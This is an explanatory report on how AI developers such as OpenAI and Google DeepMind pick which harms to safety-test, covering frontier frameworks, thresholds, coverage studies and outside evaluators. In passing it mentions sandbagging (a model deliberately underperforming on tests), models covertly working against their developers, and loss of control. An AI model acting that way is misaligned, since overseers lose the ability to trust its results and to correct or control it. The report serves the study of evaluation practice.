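# How AI developers choose which risks to test, and which harms go untested

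## What a safety evaluation is and where the choice of risks is made

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, test each new model before they release it. Some tests measure skills such as mathematics or programming. Others are safety evaluations, which are systematic tests of whether a model can cause, or tends to cause, a given harm. A tester might check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, or whether it repeats private details from its training text. A general-purpose chatbot could conceivably cause more kinds of harm than a developer has time to test for before a release, so every developer tests for some harms and not others.

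The developer's choice of risks matters because few people outside the company repeat its tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the results in its documentation, partly because reading them takes no computing power. Regulators also use benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

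### The main terms

A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation. Reuel and colleagues define it as a standardised set of data, tasks and metrics for comparing models, including over time. For example, a set of five hundred questions with an answer key is a benchmark. A three-month study of how nurses use a chatbot is an evaluation but not a benchmark, and researchers can't quickly repeat it on a new model.

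Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to American war games in which some soldiers played the enemy. They were called "red" because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. In AI, the term covers both searching for unforeseen harms and checking a particular safeguard. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) points out that the search needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like, while the check may work better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that has only checked a safeguard can still truthfully say it red-teamed its model.

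The model's developer runs a first-party evaluation, and anyone else runs a third-party evaluation. Outside evaluators don't always choose their own questions. According to Bogen, their independence depends on who controls which systems they examine, what they may ask and what they may disclose. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to its internal models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, disputes and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators' assignments include examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and how well OpenAI monitors its largest training run. None of the assignments ITPro lists is about how a chatbot affects the people who talk to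 it.

Developers report their tests in a system card (or model card), a document they publish with the model. Researchers use these documents to calculate coverage, the share of risks on a stated list for which an evaluation exists or someone has reported one. The figure depends heavily on the list. A developer that tests for three risks has 100% coverage if the list contains only those three, but 30% if it contains seven others as well.

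### From a list of harms to a release

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide a directed evaluation into four steps: choosing a target, making it observable, measuring it and judging the result. A company preparing a release lists risks, describes how each harm would occur, chooses a test, sets a threshold, runs the test and reports the result, and a harm can drop out at any of these stages.

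The developer's own staff usually write the risk list. Gillespie and colleagues say that early red teams had to draw up their own lists of harms while design teams were still wondering what to probe for. OpenAI said it started with "an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusted from there. For the most severe risks, a company may set the list in a frontier safety framework, a written policy that names the risks it tracks, the thresholds that matter and the response to each. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

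A harm is missing from such a list either because nobody thought of it or because somebody removed it. In the framework's earlier beta version, OpenAI planned a workstream to catch "unknown unknowns". Removing a harm is a policy decision. When the 2025 version came out, the commentator thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The company also keeps a second list for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes a governance document, written with Californian and European law in mind, that covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three tracked areas. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

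Next, specialists work out how the harm would happen: who would use the model, for what, and what stands between its output and an injury. Security people call this a threat model. Without one, a tester doesn't know what to look for. The Decoder reports that OpenAI puts risks that are not well understood, or that lack sufficient evaluation methods, into separate "Research Categories". One of them is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI still considers these risks, but without the established protocols it has for tracked areas.

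The evaluation team then picks a test, and the easiest choice is one that already exists. Two sets of sentences called Winogender and Winobias were originally used to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers now commonly use them to test for "bias", because they measure how strongly a model associates gender with occupation. A developer that runs only these tests learns nothing about bias involving religion, age or disability, even though it can report having tested for "bias". Weidinger and colleagues also find that such reuse is especially common when teams have tight timelines.

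The threshold is the level of a measured capability at which a framework or a law requires a response. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. Bogen advises evaluators to define what result would worry them before they run the test, because people find it easy to be relaxed about a number they have already seen. If nobody sets a threshold for a harm, no test result rules out release. Whoever sets a threshold can also change it. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", but it dropped that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 it was revising the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

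Who runs the test affects what it finds. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts, whom Gillespie and colleagues describe as coming mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that police content on internet platforms. In an early project, Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot behave badly and then judge whether its replies were harmful, so the data didn't include harms the workers hadn't thought of. Later efforts recruited more widely. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports using more than 100 outside red-teamers for GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They tested snapshots from different stages of training, so some of what they found concerned versions that the public never used.

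The results go to the people who decide on release. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Models are also used before their public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions at each stage.

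Somebody also has to decide what goes into the system card, so a harm that was included at every earlier step can still go unreported. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how fully they described the context of the tests, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for the access and resources the evaluators had, and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them.

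### Three places to look for the same harm

Choosing a test also means choosing whether to examine a model's outputs, its effects on the people who use it, or its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Weidinger and colleagues call these the capability, human-interaction and systemic layers. To study misinformation at the capability layer, testers might count the false statements in a model's answers. At the human-interaction layer, they might measure how many readers come to believe a false answer. At the systemic layer, researchers might study whether trust in shared news sources falls as machine-written text spreads.

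A good result at one layer guarantees little at the next. A model that rarely errs may still mislead people badly if they have stopped checking its answers. The layers also differ in who can most easily evaluate them. Developers can examine outputs themselves before release. Studies of interaction need human participants, and whoever runs the finished product is often best placed to organise them. Governments and other outside bodies are often better placed to study effects on society, many of which appear only after large numbers of people have started using the system. Weidinger and colleagues argue that work at all three layers can begin before release, through pilot studies, forecasts or evidence from comparable technologies, but when they surveyed the field in 2023, they found few evaluations beyond the first layer.

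### Two harms on the same path

Help with a cyberattack is on the list, and it passes through these steps easily. The harm can be described briefly. An attacker asks the model to find a flaw in a system and write the code that exploits it. A tester can give the model some tools and a target inside a sealed-off network, then record whether it gets in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the company's Critical threshold in plain language. A model meets it if, when suitably equipped and without a human directing it at every stage, it can discover unknown security holes in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to break in through them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

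OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber that November, also with a Critical rating, but only to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the company's evidence of what the model could do, which was 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

This test still requires judgment, because someone must decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "well-protected". OpenAI first announced only that Astra might reach the level, then ran more evaluations before committing to a conclusion. A successful break-in on a test network also doesn't show how much damage real attackers would do. But the test can be completed, it needs no human subjects, and developers can use its result directly when deciding whether to release a model.

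Emotional dependence on a chatbot would fit under what Weidinger and colleagues call human autonomy and integrity harms, but it is not one of OpenAI's three tracked areas. The cause of the harm is debatable. Months of daily conversation may lead a person to withdraw from friends, or people who have already withdrawn may talk to chatbots more. A test of outputs can catch a model that urges a user to stay home and keep chatting. It will probably miss a thousand warm, reasonable replies that together have the same effect, because no single reply is harmful on its own.

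To see the harm itself, researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all. Weidinger and colleagues cite a hypothesis that isolation from overuse of technology may show up only after frequent exposure, and between a user's sessions. By the time such a study ends, the developer may well have replaced the model. There is also no accepted threshold for how much loneliness, in what share of users and over what period, should stop a release. A team can fall back on a proxy metric, a countable quantity that stands in for the harm, such as how often the model claims to miss the user. Experiments, user research and monitoring of real use can all provide evidence about dependence, but they don't give developers a conclusive answer in the weeks before a launch.

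### Untested, unreported and tested badly

If a system card doesn't mention a harm, either nobody evaluated it or somebody did and the company didn't publish the result. Readers can rarely tell which from public documents. When Reuel and colleagues graded developers' reports, a score of 0 meant "no evaluation reported", which doesn't show whether an evaluation was done. Their anonymous interviewees suggest that both things happen. One said that "there are no evals" for bias. Another said that companies leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad, which is a reason not to report them whether or not anyone has the figures.

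Apollo Research says it will publish the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI and that it can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

A badly tested harm is harder to spot than an untested one, because the system card still reports a number for it. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of stereotyping that relied on associations between pairs of words, some of them harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could score worse for knowing that Norway exports salmon. Neither Reuel and colleagues nor Staufer and colleagues judged whether the evaluations in their samples were sound. They recorded only what the reports contained, so both count a poorly tested harm as covered.

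Four explanations could account for which harms developers test. Developers may deliberately put the most severe risks first because they think preventing a catastrophe is worth more than preventing many smaller injuries. They may test what they know how to measure, and so neglect slow or diffuse harms that are harder to count. In practice, safety staff who are short of time may make the choice, much as teachers and police officers, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, make policy through everyday discretion. Or companies may test where a result helps to sell the product, protects their reputation or satisfies a regulator, and neglect harms where a finding would only hurt the company.

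## What studies of evaluation coverage have found

Each of those explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern of neglect. Several groups of researchers have tried to find the actual pattern by counting. Some went through system cards, some collected published tests, and some traced who had run the tests. Their results are hard to combine because each group started from its own list of harms and counted something different.

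### What developers report when they release a model

The largest count of developers' own reports, by Reuel and colleagues, covers what they call social impact. For the version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they scored the documents accompanying 186 model releases from more than 50 organisations, most of them companies. They also collected 248 sources published after a release, 211 by outsiders and 17 by developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models.

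The researchers looked for seven things:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance, where a model works worse for some groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a dimension if it described no evaluation and 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for X". It scored 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if a reader could understand how the developer ran the test and what the result meant. A model card that gave only a figure on a named bias benchmark would get a 2. The standard was lower for environmental and financial costs, where naming the type of chip used was enough for a 1 because a reader could in principle estimate the costs from that.

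Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the entries. For 390 entries, two volunteers scored each one separately, and they agreed exactly on 85%, so disagreement between scorers is unlikely to explain the large differences below. The averages in this table come from adding up the quarterly figures that Reuel and colleagues publish.

| Dimension | Release reports scoring above 0 | Average over all 186 | Average where above 0 |
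|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Sensitive content was the best-covered dimension, yet half of the release reports contained no evaluation of it. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) mentioned any evaluation of the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Two thirds of all entries in the grid were 0.

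The second row makes financial costs look better covered than they are. Nearly all the reports that cover them scored 1, which a developer could get by listing its hardware, and many probably did only that. Fewer reports cover bias, but those that do usually give an actual result. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that developers care more about disclosing their costs than about testing for bias.

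Scores vary widely between companies. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven dimensions, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. Eleven developers, including xAI and Tencent, scored 0 on every dimension, although Tencent had only one release in the sample and xAI had three. Meta ranks near the top largely because of its score on environmental costs, where it averaged 2.75 and Anthropic 0. Their scores on bias are much closer, with Meta at 1.5 and Anthropic at 1.22.

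These scores also exclude a large part of what some companies test. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that companies ran jointly with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but left them out because they covered subjects, such as biosecurity, that fall outside the seven dimensions. A developer would gain no points for testing whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. So Anthropic's 0.51 doesn't show that Anthropic tests less than Google overall.

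### How far outsiders are ahead

First-party reports averaged 0.77 out of 3 and third-party reports averaged 2.64, but much of the difference comes from how the two kinds of report got into the sample. The averages therefore don't establish that outsiders examine social harms more than three times as thoroughly as developers do.

Reuel and colleagues scored every release report on all seven dimensions, including any the developer had not written about. A developer that published excellent work on bias and nothing else would get one 3 and six 0s, for an average of 0.43. The researchers found outside studies by searching for terms such as "stereotype", "toxic" and "carbon", and scored each study only on the dimensions it covered. An outside paper with the same content as the developer's report would therefore average 3.

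Two other features of the sample raise the outsiders' average. Apart from leaderboards, the researchers mostly included peer-reviewed outside work, and reviewers expect authors to explain their methods. The outside sources also yield 2,719 scored entries, so a well-documented paper that tests twenty models probably counts about twenty times in the average.

Dropping the 0s from the developers' scores too gives a rough correction. Where a release report mentioned an evaluation, the average score was 1.70, which cuts the gap with outsiders by about half, from 1.87 points to 0.94. The 0s are still real omissions, and a report that skips privacy risks doesn't help a reader who wants to know about them. But the 0s measure how many subjects a developer covered, while the outsiders' average of 2.64 measures how carefully they described subjects they had already chosen.

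Developers' release reports average only 0.56, so the figure of 0.77 probably includes studies that developers published after release, although Reuel and colleagues don't say so. If it does, those later studies must average about 2, which would fit the researchers' remark that developers' later reports tend to be more comprehensive. Developers seem to explain themselves much better when they set out to write about one harm than when they write a launch document.

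In their results for single companies, Reuel and colleagues count omissions on both sides, giving outsiders a 0 for any dimension on which nobody had evaluated that company's models. Outsiders then average 2.11 for Google against Google's own 1.30, and 1.66 for Anthropic against 0.51. For AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli company, the figures are 0.43 and 0.29. This comparison favours the outsiders in a different way, because it sets dozens of research teams against one company's launch documents. Outsiders score higher whichever way the averages are calculated, so the finding that developers describe their social evaluations in less detail looks sound, but the measured size of the gap looks unreliable.

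Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others steady. They adjusted for the type of organisation, its location, the year and whether the public could download the model. On six of the seven dimensions, the odds that a report reached a higher score were between about 9 and 100 times lower if it came from the developer. The adjustment rules out some explanations, such as a difference between companies and universities. It can't remove the effect of the search, in which the researchers chose outside studies for covering the dimension in question. For moderation labour, the main regression's estimate is close to zero and very uncertain, as expected with no outside evaluations of it in the sample.

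Outsiders also leave gaps. Just over half of their 2,719 entries are about sensitive content, which is also the dimension developers cover most, and only 6% are about privacy. Outsiders concentrate on popular models, mainly American and Chinese ones, so a model with few users may get no outside scrutiny. They can prompt a chatbot and count stereotypes in its answers, but they need the developer's cooperation to find out what the company paid its moderators or how much electricity a training run used.

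### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues report that developers now disclose less about bias and environmental impact than they used to. The figures below group their quarterly averages for release reports by year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
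| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| All seven dimensions | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Reuel and colleagues date the sharp fall in environmental reporting to after the third quarter of 2023, but the figure for release reports had already dropped from 1.43 in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.75 in the first quarter of 2023. It then stayed fairly level through 2024 and dropped again in 2025.

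Yearly averages can fall even if no developer changes what it reports. Universities and non-profits report more about environmental impact than companies do, so a year with more company releases tends to have a lower average. Following one developer over time avoids this problem. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for OPT and for the first two versions of Llama, its family of downloadable language models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

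A company that calculated and published its emissions in 2022 presumably still knew how to in 2025, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this kind of decline. Reuel and colleagues conclude that shifting incentives explain the environmental figures better than technical difficulty does, and their interviews with developers support this conclusion.

Between the second quarter of 2025 and the third, the last in the sample, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, for sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and for privacy from 0 to 0.64. The overall average reached its highest level since early 2024. The score for environmental costs fell from 0.27 to 0.18, and the score for moderation labour stayed at 0. The third quarter had only 11 releases, and four reports with full marks could account for its entire bias score, so it would be rash to call this a recovery. But the evidence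 of a decline is now much stronger for environmental costs than for bias.

The researchers collected their material between July and October 2025, so the study includes no models from 2026 and cannot show whether coverage has since improved or worsened. Release reports also miss whatever a developer publishes later. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, and Google published environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 well after its launch. Such results are useful to historians and regulators, but they come too late for a hospital or bank that chose the model in its first month.

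### Which tests exist at all

Some researchers have counted the available tests rather than the ones developers report, since a developer can hardly report a test that doesn't exist. In an early account of what safety testing missed, Weidinger and colleagues collected published safety evaluations of generative AI in 2023, whether or not any developer had used them before a release, and put the collection online. The team all worked at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. They called current practice heterogeneous and ad hoc because organisations ran different tests and outsiders could rarely compare the results.

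Their survey identified three gaps, one of which concerned systems that produce images, sound or video. They proposed remedies, including transcribing a system's output and applying tests written for text. This takes few resources, but it loses anything a transcript can't capture, such as a mocking tone of voice.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, searched computing research for ways to measure whether an AI system follows ethical principles, and found 791 measures in 257 papers. They used a list of eleven principles from an earlier review of AI ethics guidelines. About 90% of the measures concerned four of these principles: fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%). The rest concerned the other seven, which include dignity, sustainability, and freedom and autonomy.

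Rismani and colleagues also recorded which part of a system each measure examined. Of the measures, 57% examined the model itself, 43% examined its output, and only 25% examined how people interact with that output, with some measures covering more than one part. Nearly nine in ten fairness measures examined the model or its output, whereas every measure of dignity, solidarity, or freedom and autonomy examined the interaction. So the principles with the fewest measures were often ones that researchers could study only by involving people.

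Most of this literature predates the current generation of chatbots. The database searches covered papers published from January 2017 to August 2023, and many of the measures were meant for systems that sort people, such as loan applicants, into categories. One common fairness measure, which compares how often a system gives a positive decision to members of different groups, has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that writes essays.

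Even so, two thirds of the release reports contained no evaluation of bias, despite the 367 fairness measures. Some of those measures would need adapting and others may be poor, but it is hard to believe that none were usable, so a shortage of measures can't be the whole reason bias went untested. For freedom and autonomy, however, even a willing developer would have found few measures to choose from.

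### Who runs the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models, the most advanced on the market, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The study covered 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of these themselves, and other organisations ran the rest, roughly two per card.

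The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supply most of the funding, and the researchers found more concentration than chance would produce. They could map only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be others.

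METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments of frontier risks. It is funded by donations, though the companies have given it access to models and free usage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the wider field as a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies. Many of the private evaluators concentrate on particular risks, and only a few developers take part, all voluntarily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations.

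This finding is compatible with that of Reuel and colleagues, who found outsiders doing the more thorough work, because the two studies cover different outsiders. Those in Reuel and colleagues' sample are mostly academic teams that picked a model, tested it for bias or toxic language and published a paper, usually without asking the developer. The outsiders who appear in a system card normally needed the company's cooperation, and the best-known of them specialise in severe dangers. Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded joint reports by such groups. Outside evaluation of social harms can therefore be plentiful while the outside evaluation that a developer cites at release remains thin.

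The distinction matters for anyone who hopes outsiders will fill the gaps. An academic paper on bias may come out months after the launch, and no one at the company has to read it, whereas the people who wrote a system card have at least seen the evaluations in it. Funders can also expand the work on some harms and not others. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month project on manipulation evaluations for the European Union's AI Office. The grant does not support work on other harms, such as the working conditions of moderators.

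The 68% figure is a share of evaluations, and people can divide the same work into one evaluation or ten. A short multiple-choice test and a month of expert probing may each count once. Readers also can't tell from the figure which risks developers tested internally, or whether an outsider would have reached a different result.

### What a reported score leaves out

Even when a developer reports a test result, readers may be unable to tell what it means. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that gathers scattered evaluation results into records with a common format. At the time of the paper, the tool held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics and programming as well as safety, so the findings describe evaluation reporting in general.

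The first problem is that records of tests often omit the settings used. A language model's score can change with the wording of the question, the maximum length of the answer, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

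Organisations rarely check each other's results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate might not hold for all the unchecked scores, since people may be more likely to repeat a test when they already doubt the result. It is still high enough to justify some suspicion of a system card figure that no one else has reported.

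Even when a developer names a benchmark, readers may not know which part of it was tested. The team gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known family of mathematics problems. Their tool traces the claim to the advanced part of a 500-problem version, with accuracy as the metric. Safety benchmarks have similar subdivisions. If a company ran a broad safety suite and published a single score, a coverage study would record the suite as reported, but the average could conceal a poor result on self-harm if the model did well on violent content.

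These results depend on how the team collects its data, which comes from a community archive and from benchmark descriptions that software extracts from papers and websites. A detail could be blank because the evaluator never published it or because it was lost during collection. The team also wrote its own list of the details a complete benchmark description should have. The typical benchmark is only 10.7% complete by that standard, and a shorter list would have produced a higher figure.

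### How the list of harms changes the answer

The same difficulty affects every coverage figure. Suppose Developer A publishes tests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement and sensitive content. Developer B publishes tests for sensitive content, bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental costs and cyberattacks. One researcher scores both developers against Reuel and colleagues' seven social dimensions, and another scores them against four severe risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

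| List | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven social dimensions | 1 of 7 (14%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Four severe risks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Both lists together | 4 of 11 (36%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Two researchers can read the same documents and reach different but correct conclusions because they check for different harms. One working from a list of social harms will report that Developer A neglects them and that no developer covers moderation labour, while one working from a list of severe harms will report that Developer B is careless about catastrophes and that no developer covers loss of control.

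Even with a merged list, which developer leads depends on how the list divides risks. Developer B leads partly because seven of the list's eleven entries are social. Suppose someone divides biological weapons into finding, making and spreading a pathogen, and cyberattacks into finding a flaw, exploiting it and avoiding detection. If the existing tests cover all of these parts, the developers tie at 8 out of 15, though neither has run any more tests.

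Studies of evaluation coverage can find neglect only in the categories they use. Reuel and colleagues' seven dimensions and the eleven principles that Rismani and colleagues used don't include loss of control, so neither team could have found that it was neglected, however rarely developers test for it. A study that used only the three areas OpenAI tracks in its *Preparedness Framework* would likewise be unable to find that developers neglect bias.

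Reuel and colleagues chose their list to cover dimensions that a developer controls and can often assess without knowing how customers will use the model. They considered some other lists too detailed to apply and others too coarse or too narrow. These are sensible reasons, but they led the team to leave out the part of the original taxonomy that deals with people and society, including effects on trust and inequality.

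Emotional dependence on a chatbot also falls outside the seven dimensions. A developer could study it in thousands of users for a year, publish every result and still score 0 on all seven, while a competitor that ignored the subject would lose no points. Dependence would fit better under freedom and autonomy, a principle on the list that Rismani and colleagues used, but that principle has very few measures. A harm can therefore be missing from both the developer's list and the list used by researchers who check on developers, in which case no coverage figure will show the gap.

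Reuel and colleagues worry that drawing attention to gaps in reporting might encourage superficial compliance. Their scale allows this, because one vague sentence on each of the seven dimensions would earn an average of 1.0, well above the 0.56 that release reports achieved. They also warn that heavier reporting requirements could burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries most.

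Coverage scores also weight every entry on a list equally. A developer can raise its score as much by disclosing its electricity use as by testing whether its model would help someone start a pandemic. Someone who thinks the pandemic risk matters a thousand times more might leave six social dimensions untested to free up staff for pandemic testing, and that decision would count as six failures in a coverage study based on social harms.

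## The case for testing the most severe risks first

A developer that leaves social harms untested so that its staff can test for pandemic risks may be making the right decision, even if its coverage score is low. One reason is that testing time is limited. OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* that it now releases models more often and so needs tests it can repeat quickly. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and keeps slower work, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence. A team with time for only two slow studies before a launch has to choose which two harms to study.

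Developers have a strong reason to test first for harms they can't reverse. A company that discovers its chatbot gives worse answers in Swahili can retrain it. The poor answers will already have harmed some Swahili speakers, but later users will benefit from the correction. If a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic, retraining it won't help people who are already infected. Most industries learn about safety partly from accidents, which doesn't work when the first accident could be the catastrophe. The central thesis of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* was that catastrophic risk calls for "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it is safe to proceed.

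Developers can also run tests that outsiders can't. Before a release, only the developer has the model. It can prepare a version that almost never refuses a request, give it the best available tools, and find out what a determined attacker might eventually get from it. An academic with a subscription to the finished product can test it for stereotypes, but will mostly see refusals when making dangerous requests. So it seems sensible for developers to spend their testing time on dangers that few others can examine. This argument doesn't always favour severe risks, however, because only the developer holds the conversation logs that might show users becoming dependent on a chatbot.

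OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a good example of early detection. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. If OpenAI had waited for problems to show up among users, some of those users could have been attackers.

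### How the frameworks select risks

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A capability becomes a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria below. The examples in the last column are invented, except for nuclear weapons.

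| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | Something that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable "causal pathway" from the model to severe harm | A general fear that AI will go wrong somehow |
| Measurable | Tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Nuclear weapons, which outsiders can't fully study without classified information |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that reaches the bar above | A fraud that costs bank customers $50 million |
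| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't achieve, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | A mass-mailing scam that criminals already run just as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody has a feasible way to remedy | A gradual loss of skill that people could relearn |

This list dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been planning to change it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company said that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes a framework for its newer practices as still in preparation. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it linked to the April 2025 update, and CNA reported another Critical rating in November.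 The five criteria therefore appear to have remained in force in late 2026.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, and severity is just one of them. A risk that fails any of the others is left out, however many people it could kill. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, partly because of the classified information involved and partly because of physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Those are reasonable grounds, but concern for catastrophe alone doesn't explain the move. The requirement that a risk be measurable also affects which risks are tracked, and it would do so even at a company that cared only about severity.

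Severity more clearly affects which tests come first within a single category of risk. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it thinks a biological attack could be worse, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both kinds of risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", which are thresholds for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework should address risks "in proportion to their severity", and that it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, covers two groups of risks. The first is misuse, which covers weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The second covers AI systems that speed up AI research, and models that might work against their developers. This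 version also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these levels but criticised the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to anyone else.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing this type of policy. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it adopted two reports that parallel Anthropic's, one on what a model can do and one on the safeguards around it. Developers that follow similar procedures can still choose different risks to test.

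### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they put severe risks first, yet in 2025 they made opposite decisions about persuasion. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had tracked since its first framework, and did not make it a research category. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

OpenAI's two main reasons were that persuasion risks don't meet its criteria, which it tied to its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on standards for recording where digital content comes from and its support for state legislation on the subject. It also said it bans the use of its products for political campaigning, investigates influence operations, and continues to study the persuasive and emotional effects of its models. thezvi objected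 that the need for society to act doesn't excuse the developer from doing its part. He had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the first version of the framework, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

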